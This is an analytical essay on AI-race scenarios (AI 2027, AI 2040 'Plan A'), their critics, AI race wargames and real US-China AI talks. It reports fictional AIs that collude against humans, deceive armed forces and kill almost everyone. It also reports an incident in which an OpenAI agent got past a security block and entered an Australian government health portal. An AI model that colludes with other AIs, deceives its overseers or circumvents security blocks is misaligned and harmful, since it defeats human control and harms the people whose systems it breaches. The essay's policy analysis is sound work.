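In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears that the United States could soon change China's government at will, and Chinese researchers have also convinced him that AI might escape human control. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them.

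Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 then agree to work together against the humans. Each convinces its own country's armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand over more of their military to AI. In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race. Each will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a system that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have designed together and whose goal is supposed to be the flourishing of both nations. International monitors watch the United States replace its chips.

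The agreement is a real compromise, but only between the two AIs. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and has no rival left to restrain it. It expands its factories for several months with official permission, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In both endings of AI 2027, the AIs propose a joint successor, monitors confirm that the old chips are gone, and the public is relieved, so an inspector would have great difficulty telling the two treaties apart. Most people survive in one ending because Safer-4 was loyal to its makers, but none of these inspections would have shown that it was. Such a treaty protects people only if somebody has already worked out how to make a superintelligence do what they want.

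### Doubts about the contract

*AI-2027 Response*, a forum post by Gatlen, questions whether rival AIs could make such a deal, focusing on the race ending. The weaker AI would struggle to check that the stronger one wasn't cheating in the design of their successor. It might reasonably refuse the deal, like someone offered a used car by a seller who knows far more about it. The gap is large in the race ending, where DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028 and Agent-5 is far beyond human level a few months later. The two countries' AIs are closer in the slowdown ending, at least in February 2028, when America's speeds up research by a factor of 200 and China's by a factor of 150.

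A joint successor would also need a mixture of both systems' goals. An AI's goals may be spread through its whole network, with no separate part that an engineer could copy into another system. Gatlen gives about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values accurately, and labels such numbers as intuition. This objection is weaker against the treaty in the slowdown ending, where Consensus-1 has to enforce a list of terms and needn't share anyone's goals.

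Gatlen suggests a simpler contract. Suppose that a fight would destroy both systems half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40% of the time and DeepCent-2 10%. A lottery with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent-2 and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5 would double each system's chance of survival. Like Powell's lottery, it gives the loser no reason to accept the result. Gatlen admits to knowing little about verifiable contracts, and the post doesn't show that superintelligent systems couldn't find a solution. But *AI 2027* doesn't show how they would find one either. It calls co-designing an AI bound to a treaty "impossible today" and expects it to be easy once researchers can align a superintelligence.

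Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects to the scenario's assumption that the leading AI gains almost godlike power while everyone else's defences stay much the same. If other countries could defend themselves, Consensus-1 couldn't impose a world government or kill everyone so easily. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* challenged him to write out how the AIs would fail after winning the trust of political and business leaders, and predicted that he would find it hard.

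The AI Futures Project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption that one American company dominates, and gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. Consensus-1 ends up as an enforcer in this story too. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong version, it caps one AI's share of the resources in space at 25% and another's at 50%, and leaves the rest to humans. When a bargain has more parties, there are more designers to check and a greater chance that one of them is lying.

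Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* finds the human leaders unconvincing. It argues that great powers fear anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence, so a committee on the verge of a decisive lead would not be "jubilant", as it is in the race ending. Both governments would want to verify each other's abilities and have their own verified. If that is right, the talks of December 2027 had a better chance than the scenario gives them. The review also complains that other countries appear only as "background extras".

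### What the authors claim for it

Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the scenario's website that their aim is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not "a recommendation or exhortation". They add in a footnote that they hope none of it happens, and that the second ending was harder to write. In an appendix, they describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how people might muddle through, with luck and with virtuous people winning the power struggles. They also admit that this ending relies on optimistic assumptions about how quickly researchers learn to control AI.

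This is a fair answer to anyone who reads the secret treaty as advice. *AI 2027* also deserves credit for letting the human negotiations fail, when most entries in the Future of Life Institute's contest had to make peace succeed. But a forecast has to explain why its events happen, and *AI 2027* explains the failed talks and the treaty's enforcement far better than the treaty's terms or the world government. Max Harms, writing for himself in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), considers only the race ending realistic and thinks the slowdown ending relies on wildly optimistic miracles.

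Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work in August 2026, sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The team itself recommends that governments make a deal while people still control AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team's call for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

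## A negotiated slowdown: AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. The scenario runs year by year from 2027 to 2040 and centres on an agreement that the United States and China reach in 2029. Few imagined futures, if any, show a settlement between the two countries in so much detail. In the team's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, the diplomats fail and two AI systems make a treaty for them.

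Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, with Larsen having the final say on its content. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, they wrote their policy proposal as a story to test it, because they believe most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed.

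### An America that chooses well

In the scenario, the American government makes only good choices, because Larsen and colleagues are recommending what it should do. Other governments, including China's, behave as the team thinks they really would, and try to thwart the United States whenever they have a reason to. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages but isn't listed as an author, describes this arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he says America is wise "by narrative fiat".

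This is a reasonable way to advise American policymakers, the readers Larsen and colleagues have in mind. It also means that AI 2040 assumes America's consent and only has to explain why signing would be in China's interests.

The alternatives in *AI 2040* show how much depends on that premise. Larsen and colleagues sketch four other American strategies, and Hamamoto summarises them:

- Plan B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the extra lead on safety.
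- Plan C: let the leading American company spend part of its lead on safety.
- Plan D: race at nearly full speed.
- Plan S: halt frontier development indefinitely, also by agreement with China.

In Plan C the two governments discuss a deal, but the talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance for itself and the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its datacentres. In Plan A the United States lets them in because the president makes a different decision. The story doesn't explain how a president would persuade Congress, the armed forces and the AI companies to accept Chinese inspectors, beyond making AI the biggest issue of the 2028 election.

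The deal would also have to last from 2029 to 2040, through the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. A change of president was enough to end American participation in the Iran nuclear deal.

### The year of the agreement

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 the datacentres under construction cost twice as much as the American military budget. Several alarming episodes convince officials that they are losing control of events, but analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage. In 2029 the president declares that the race must end and proposes joint rules, which China accepts.

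Beijing has several reasons to want a treaty. Like the Americans, China's leaders have been worrying about unrest, lost jobs and AI that nobody controls. They also fear what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first. In 2029 China is behind in both AI models and compute, and its shortage of compute will widen the gap in models. A tie enforced by treaty would therefore leave it better off than the race. In Fearon's terms, China is the declining state, and the deal would stop its decline before it has to choose between fighting and submitting.

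The two governments still don't trust each other. The agreement is supposed to leave each side better off even if the other is cheating as hard as it can, so the first year's measures are crude and easy to check:

1. The owners of large datacentres and their suppliers, including the chip factories, publish their major purchases and sales. Analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites.
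2. All new training runs stop. Companies can keep running the models they already have, while each side fits devices in the other's datacentres to confirm that nobody is training a new one.
3. Other countries join. By the end of the year most of the world belongs to what is now called the Consortium.

Development starts again in 2030 under permanent rules. The pause gives engineers time to finish the monitoring equipment, which Astral Codex Ten expects to take one or two years. Pausing first is sensible because neither government has to rely on devices that nobody has built yet, but it means American companies must stop training when they are furthest ahead.

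### How many chips stay hidden

The declarations begin with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (about $100 million worth). One H100-equivalent is the amount of AI hardware that can do the same work as one H100 chip. Within a year, the declarations cover every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

About 1% of chip sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers. Half of the missing chips later turn up in datacentres that analysts find on satellite images. For the rest, the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

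According to Hamamoto, in the main text each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its compute. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander reports a more widely quoted estimate, that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. He assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose within that time.

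In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one co-author explained that AI progress depends heavily on compute and that a secret project would have very little. The scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The secret Chinese project in one of the side branches has about 500,000. The open research effort before the pause therefore had about two hundred times as much compute, so work that would have taken the open companies a year could take the secret project much longer. A reader worked out from the branch that the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044.

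The two sets of numbers don't match, though. A stock of 500,000 is 0.25% of 200 million, and 1.5% would be 3 million. The LessWrong explanation covers the smaller project. It doesn't show that a project with six times as much compute would also need more than ten years, and a government deciding whether to sign would want to see that calculation.

The secret project could also read everyone else's research, since the deal makes almost all of it public. The author replied that the Consortium tries to advance by building more datacentres and discourages better algorithms, so a cheat would have less to copy. By 2040, in the scenario, new technology such as reliable lie detectors makes everyone confident that no secret project exists. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors in that world at about two in three. The team is less sure that inspectors would find a project of this size without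 them, but still thinks it very probable.

### Shared limits and fixed shares

Four principles govern AI development from 2030 onwards:

- Buy time. The Consortium slows down whenever it needs to in order to be confident that AI is safe.
- Total research transparency. Developers publish almost all their research, while people's use of AI stays private.
- Diffuse AI broadly. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, because they can see how the best models work.
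- Reversibility. Progress comes from larger datacentres wherever possible, because a government can switch off a datacentre but can't recall an algorithm.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models and sell them to the whole world. They work in monitored datacentres and under a ceiling on capability, which the United States and China raise together and at the same rate. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops raising the ceiling so that researchers can work on safety.

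The shared ceiling is meant to solve the commitment problem. If neither side's AI can pull ahead, neither has to fear bargaining from a weaker position in five years. Larsen and colleagues extend the same idea to the physical economy. The United States gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China gets 20%, and all other countries together get 45%. These shares stay fixed as the total grows, so China always has four chips for every seven American ones.

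Without such a rule, growth alone could upset the balance. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an America that grows by 150% a year while China grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be about nine times what it was at the start. The Consortium therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all members can monitor.

In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared this to science fantasy. If he is right, the plan's promised dividends to citizens are far too high, but diplomacy would be easier because slower growth would shift power more slowly.

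The limit on algorithms is the weakest of these. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to spend less on inventing better methods if rivals can copy them immediately. A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion reported that Dean had since accepted on a podcast that this limit would have to depend mostly on regulation. Another reader imagined an ordinary kind of regulatory failure that a scenario about wise leaders can easily miss. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its model seem a little cleverer. The American regulator, with 200 staff and dozens of other complaints to deal with, takes months to raise the matter. By then companies in Europe and America have copied the method, nothing disastrous has happened, and no president wants a crisis over it. This reader doubted that regulators could slow such progress by more than half, and thought that governments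 would control factories and chips much more competently.

The monitoring needed to enforce the limits threatens the privacy of everyone who uses AI. *Plan A*'s inspectors tap the cables inside datacentres, and the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this would let governments read almost anything people do with AI. The plan protects some users by forbidding companies to keep records of their requests, but it caps compute with this full protection at 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cap for compute with no protection is 100 billion, a million times as much. The post adds that Larsen and colleagues worked out elaborate penalties for a country that leaves the deal but none for a government that ignores the privacy rule. One co-author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work if much more of the compute were private.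 More private compute would improve the plan, but it wouldn't give either government a reason to follow the privacy rule.

Larsen and colleagues need the deal to hold only until people can trust AI, which in the story takes until about 2040. Regulators then loosen the limits and hand over so much to AI systems that humans could no longer shut them all down. Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten post that elected and party leaders would still make policy after the handover, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse an order to launch them. The human treaty therefore gives way to something like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, except that governments first get ten years of public research in which to check the AI before they depend on it.

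### Datacentres as hostages

The threat behind the agreement is *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each country builds its new datacentres in a foreign country where its rival could easily attack them. China's are in Canada, next to the United States, and America's are in Mongolia, next to China. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese datacentres. China would destroy its own chips rather than let the Americans have them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

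A country that breaks the agreement would therefore expect to lose most of its compute. This threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one because it does not involve threatening a city. The loss would also be far greater than from the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The two ideas are closely related, and Hendrycks complained in the AI Futures Project discussion that Larsen and colleagues had not cited his paper. One of them apologised and promised a footnote.

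The arrangement applies to new datacentres, so it offers little protection at first, when nearly all chips are still at home. The protection grows quickly because the scenario's total compute rises from about 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. By then the original chips are only about 0.3% of the total, so their location hardly matters.

A country might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that destroying everyone's compute would benefit whichever side depended on it less. Suppose America's economy is worth 150 and China's 100, and compute supports 60% of the American economy but only 40% of the Chinese one. Destroying all of it would leave each economy at 60, so both countries would be much poorer but China would have caught up. A Chinese government that cared mainly about relative power might find this attractive,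 and an American president would know that before signing. The Chinese government, in turn, might worry that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction on impulse.

The critic also worries that nobody could be sure when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows the other has radar. But the sign that a rival is building dangerous AI would be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. If experts rarely gave a clear warning, leaders on both sides would come to expect someone to use the threat for a different purpose.

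Vulnerable datacentres may also tempt an attacker who hopes to capture them intact. A successful surprise raid would give the United States the Chinese chips in Canada as well as whatever it could keep of its own, and China would have the same opportunity in Mongolia. The team's September 2026 summary of the plan proposes self-destruct switches on datacentres. A reliable switch would remove the reward for a raid by destroying the chips before soldiers reached them. But a hacker or an electrical fault could also trigger the switches, wiping out a large part of a national economy in what could look like an act of war.

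Small violations are even harder to punish. One reader on LessWrong argued that countries seldom break a treaty openly, and more often interfere in deniable ways that are too minor to justify retaliation. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model slightly above the ceiling, the United States could complain or start a process that would ruin both economies. Reciprocal penalties could provide some intermediate responses, such as suspending a few of the other side's permits, but the agreement needs to specify them before the first dispute.

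### Who decides what is too dangerous

One such dispute in *AI 2040* begins in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results with continual learning, a method that would let a model keep acquiring skills after its release. The method could be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine the safety rules, because inspectors approve a model by studying what it can do before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The disagreement reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. The two leaders "bargain and threaten" and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

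The scenario's general rule is that the Consortium bans whatever most countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". *Is it Actually a Deal?* regards this as half a deal, because countries sign agreements largely to settle disputes without resorting to raw power, as members of the World Trade Organization do when they take a complaint to its panels. *Plan A* gives each side the ability to cripple the other's economy but doesn't specify what they should do before using it. The critic asks whether the plan is to have regular standoffs like the Cuban missile crisis.

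The critic also doubts that the omission is an accident, because any procedure that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote. If the decisions depend on bargaining power, the critic argues, Larsen and colleagues have no grounds for assuming that those decisions will be as wise as in the story, where the Consortium pauses at the right moment and ensures that publicly released AI is bad at AI research.

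One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author argued that even without fixed procedures, governments that could see each other's research and threaten each other's compute would be better off than they are now. The author invited the critic to suggest something better and said the team might work on it later. The critic answered that officials would be reluctant to sign so vague an agreement, because the risk of putting the economy at a rival's mercy is concrete, while the risk of an AI takeover is diffuse and uncertain.

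Both points are sound but concern different questions. The author compares a working deal with no deal, while the critic asks how the deal would come about. The critic's question matters more for explaining a peace.

A rule that bans any new training method until both governments approve it might fill part of the gap between a telephone call and the destruction of the datacentres. The two governments raise the capability ceiling in roughly this way, and the quarrel of 2031 ends similarly. They would not need a tiebreaker, because a method they disagreed about would stay banned. Each could still block a method just to hurt the other's companies, or demand concessions on trade or Taiwan in return for its approval. The rule would be irritating to work with, but better than having no intermediate step.

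### Whether both sides would sign

China's reason for signing depends on its belief that it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would believe this. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists fields where China is ahead, including batteries, drones, industrial robots, electricity and most metals. It is uncertain whether the American lead will grow, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether Beijing would recognise the danger even if both were true. A confident rising power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it does not expect.

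The author who replied conceded much of this. The argument that China would consent would be significantly weaker if China caught up or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind generally gains most from one.

This answer exposes a difficulty for the whole plan, which is that whatever makes the agreement more attractive to one country makes it less attractive to the other. If America is well ahead, China should welcome an enforced tie, and America has the most to lose from it. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion argued against signing from the American side. During the pause, China could catch up with the best existing models, and no company could gain a new lead because all research would be public. If the deal then failed, dozens of laboratories around the world might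 be able to build superintelligence, where previously only one or two American companies could. An author had answered a similar point by saying that the Consortium would be confident by 2040 that nobody was cheating. That addresses the risk of secret projects, but not America's loss of its lead.

Fear of AI itself can still make a deal possible. In Fearon's model, the range of possible deals is as wide as the losses that both sides expect from fighting. If each government believes that a race could end with AI out of anyone's control, each expects a large loss even if it wins, and so can accept terms that would otherwise look like surrender. *Plan A* therefore works only if both governments fear the technology as well as each other. If only the Chinese leaders are afraid, the United States races, and if neither government is afraid, neither has a reason to sign a treaty.

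Another reader objected that *AI 2040* treats China as a single actor. The scenario distinguishes between the interests of the American president, Congress and the heads of AI companies. For China, it focuses mostly on what would be good for the country, although Xi and a small circle around him would make the decision. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich might reduce those leaders' power over them. Someone else replied that losing the race would put the same leaders in much greater danger, since the United States could remove or even kill them.

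That reply is persuasive if the leaders see the choice in those terms. The reader who made it admitted that so far the leaders don't, and that they seem to view AI as an important economic and military technology, much as the American government does. Larsen and colleagues have to assume that Beijing will share their view of the danger by 2029. The critic thinks *AI 2027* relied on a similar convergence of opinion and predicted it badly.

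### What a collapse would leave behind

Compute keeps growing while the deal lasts. If the deal failed in 2034, the next race could be much faster than the one the two powers had avoided, because they would have about three hundred times the compute that existed when they stopped racing, huge numbers of robots, and a published record of five years of AI research.

This worried several people in the AI Futures Project discussion. One wanted the two governments to dismantle the chip industry instead, destroying the factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding it might take ten or twenty years, which would leave time to revive a broken agreement. The commenter also argued that *Plan A* is more exposed to a secret project than it appears. A hidden AI cleverer than everyone else's could seize a few per cent of the enormous datacentres and use the existing robots. In a world with few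 chips and robots, it would have to build everything from scratch, and others could see and bomb what it built.

An author replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as *Plan A* or better. The weakness of dismantling is that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would be a trivial share of the world's compute under *Plan A* but might be decisive if the world had destroyed most of the rest. The author thought it was unclear which effect would be larger.

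The plan's main protection against a faster second race is the threat to destroy the datacentres. That might work if the agreement ended in a sudden betrayal, but arms agreements often end more slowly, as New START did. If China withdrew its inspectors over a quarrel about Taiwan and promised to send them back, an American president would have to decide whether to destroy much of the world's economy in response. Most would probably wait, which would leave the compute intact if a second race began.

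Larsen and colleagues designed the plan around the possibility that the agreement might not last. They prefer it to Plan S mainly because they expect a complete halt to collapse within about a decade, before researchers had learned enough to make the next race safer. Under *Plan A*, researchers would use the years of agreement to do that work with increasingly capable AI. The choice between the two plans therefore depends partly on whether it is better for a failed deal to leave the world with more knowledge or with fewer chips.

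### The odds and what has changed since July

*Plan A* is a recommendation that its authors don't expect to become policy. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of *Plan A* at 3 to 15%, and the chance of the race in Plan D at 25 to 50%. Lifland estimates that if a president attempted *Plan A* from early 2029, there would be a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and a 42% chance of what he calls a great future. His estimates for the race are 25% and 10%. He is confident that *Plan A* is much better than Plans B, C and D, but not in the exact numbers.

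In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected objections from people who said the plan would never happen. He answered "Not with that attitude" and told them to find an alternative. This is a fair reply to someone who agrees about the danger and has nothing better to offer, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how a peaceful 2040 could come about. The low odds mean that something unusual has to happen in American politics first, and the scenario simply assumes that the president makes the right choice in 2029.

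The timetable has also become harder to meet. *AI 2040* assumes that without a deal, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. The president who proposes the deal in the scenario would not take office until January 2029. By Kokotajlo's estimate, there is about a 50% chance that the intelligence explosion the deal is meant to slow would have begun by then.

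In August the team had also changed its mind about the order of events. *AI 2040* puts the international agreement before serious regulation at home. The new proposal suggests that it may be better for the United States to regulate its own companies first and seek a wider agreement afterwards. The options include:

- a temporary pause on more capable models, including those that companies use only internally
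- a rule that companies spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work that outsiders can examine
- a ban on using the newest models to automate AI research
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

Like ChinaTalk, the team argues that limits on American companies would slow China too, since it would have less to copy. The United States could take these steps without China's agreement. It would lose some of its lead if the team is wrong about how much China copies, but Chinese leaders would have evidence that Washington was willing to accept limits. The steps would also test whether the American government can restrain its own companies. *Plan A* depends on this, since a government that can't restrain its companies is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into their datacentres.

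## What simulations and real talks between the United States and China show

Nobody can test *Plan A* before 2029, but we have some evidence about how the two countries might behave. Hundreds of people have played governments and companies in researchers' games about an AI race, and the real American and Chinese governments have talked about AI since 2023.

### A game about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game that grew out of an exercise researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours each on average.

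The players usually number 8 to 12 and form four teams. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn works like this:

1. Every team picks two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and decides how to divide its AI research.
2. The teams commit to these choices without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep some of their moves secret even afterwards.
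3. A facilitator decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

Research advances along two tracks, one for AI that understands language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error. Some advances bring dangers that players can try to reduce. The highest level is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for victory, but under some conditions everybody loses. How often players cooperate probably depends a lot on how the game sets these conditions.

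### What players did

The companies tended to side with their own country's government, so the players split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Both blocs often reached the highest level of AI at about the same time. When one bloc lost the race, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

The losing players behaved as Fearon expects of a declining state, and Hendrycks and colleagues of a country that is falling behind. But the prospect of an attack often failed to deter players from racing.

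Stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common events across the games. Players sometimes used force before the final stage too, mostly over Taiwan. Cutting off the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable.

Players reached international agreements, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that cooperation was difficult. It usually required a government to nationalise its AI companies or form a partnership with them. Nationalisation was easier for the Chinese team and partnership for the American one. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

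The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They grew more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal includes a similar promise to Beijing. Amodei's entente doesn't, and the secret treaty in *AI 2027* arranges for the Chinese government's overthrow. The facilitators add that researchers have done little work on how to write an agreement that protects both sides.

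### How much the games can prove

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew these findings from the memories of three facilitators. Each was supposed to fill in a form after every game, but they completed only 17 forms for the 43 games. Each facilitator wrote a list of lessons, and they then sorted the lessons into groups in a discussion led by a colleague who hadn't run any of the games. This method can identify recurring events, but it can't produce a reliable percentage of games that ended in a deal.

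The same three people helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. During play, they also decided things like whether a nationalisation succeeded or how safe an AI system was. A facilitator who believes cooperation is hard may make it hard for the players. The paper acknowledges these biases.

The players weren't typical either. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about AI. Most of the other groups heard of the game by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or were training to. The facilitators ran 21 games in Britain, 7 in the United States, 8 online and the rest in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore, but none in China.

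This makes the findings about China especially weak. The facilitators report that the Chinese team was generally more consistent than the American one, whose strategy suffered from elections. That may reflect how the players imagined China more than how its government behaves. Even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, and a Chinese leader is presumably harder for them to play.

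The study also had no control group. To find out whether inspections make deals more likely, for example, researchers would need to run similar games with and without them. In 2023 the designers added a set of policies for governing advanced AI that players could adopt. This might have allowed such a comparison, but they left those games out of the study.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, but the scenario doesn't report how many ended in a deal. Readers therefore can't tell whether its failed talks of December 2027 were typical of those exercises.

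### A scenario in which agreement stays partial

In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios that differ in how quickly AI advances and whether one developer or several dominate. Each scenario has two endings, because CFG wants policymakers to test their plans against a range of futures.

In the scenario *Plateau*, countries begin to cooperate by working towards a voluntary framework against AI-assisted bioterrorism. They do this through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that doesn't include China. The United States and China remain in a trade war throughout, but their AI arms race loses importance by 2027 because officials stop believing that AI will give either side a decisive military advantage.

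This is a believable way for a rivalry to cool without a treaty, since neither side needs to trust the other if there is no great prize to win. But it depends on AI being disappointing, so it doesn't help an author who wants to describe a peaceful world with AGI.

In the ending called *Decentralised mayhem*, AI starts improving again and the powers reach a limited agreement. An American company publishes a powerful model in late 2027, with safeguards to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. A group of researchers breaks the safeguards by December, and criminals use the unlocked versions to attack businesses and local governments. At first the major powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. Then hackers compromise thousands of American servers, and shutting down the infected equipment causes billions in damage.

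The United States, the European Union and China rush through matching laws that ban companies from openly publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about five times the estimate for GPT-4 in *AI 2027*.

The ban is one of the more plausible agreements. Each government protects its own people by passing the law, whatever the others do. The ban is also easy to monitor, because anyone who openly publishes a model breaks it in public.

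But the laws come too late to remove the models already online, and they lead to little else. The next AI summit attracts mostly Western countries, while NATO and the European Union strengthen their own cyber defences. CFG describes 2029 as a time of constant vigilance more than trust. The governments have agreed on one rule without settling their rivalry, and that outcome is closer to real diplomacy so far.

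### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and promised to work together on understanding the risks. The declaration contained no inspections, penalties or limits on AI.

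Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco later that month, and their governments then agreed to hold direct talks on AI. According to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. The Americans also raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments didn't hold a second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

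At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and that both countries would develop military AI carefully. As far as outsiders know, neither government had to change any of its plans as a result. Neither can easily check the other's compliance, since that would mean inspecting the systems that control nuclear weapons.

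### How the incident channel came about

Talks resumed under President Trump. He visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

Several events that year showed why they might need one. The best known was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. CCTV News also reports that in June, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data hit a security block. It found a way into an Australian government health portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the same thing happened to a Chinese government system, Beijing could easily mistake it for an American attack.

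A third incident directly involved the two countries' rivalry. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. The chatbot wrongly indicated that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

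Two days after CNN published the story on 18 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks excluded chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept the proposal.

Huxiu suggests that the ship incident led to the proposal, but points out that neither government has connected the two. The timing at most hints at a link, because the governments had already agreed to a dialogue in May, before the public knew about the ship and before the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Those events may have influenced what the officials discussed, but CNN's story and the agent incidents can't have started the talks.

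### The American and Chinese versions

The leaders endorsed the idea at their summit in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which agree on the main points. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next meeting in or by November, and would have a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

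The White House called the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese text referred to AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has ordered the American government to say "super intelligence" instead, so the title doesn't mean that the two countries are discussing superintelligence in the usual sense. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use the new term.

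Accounts also differed on how far the work had progressed. In late September, Huxiu described the incident channel as still a concept. In early October, CCTV News quoted Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, as saying he understood it was already running. But on 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the governments were still setting it up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

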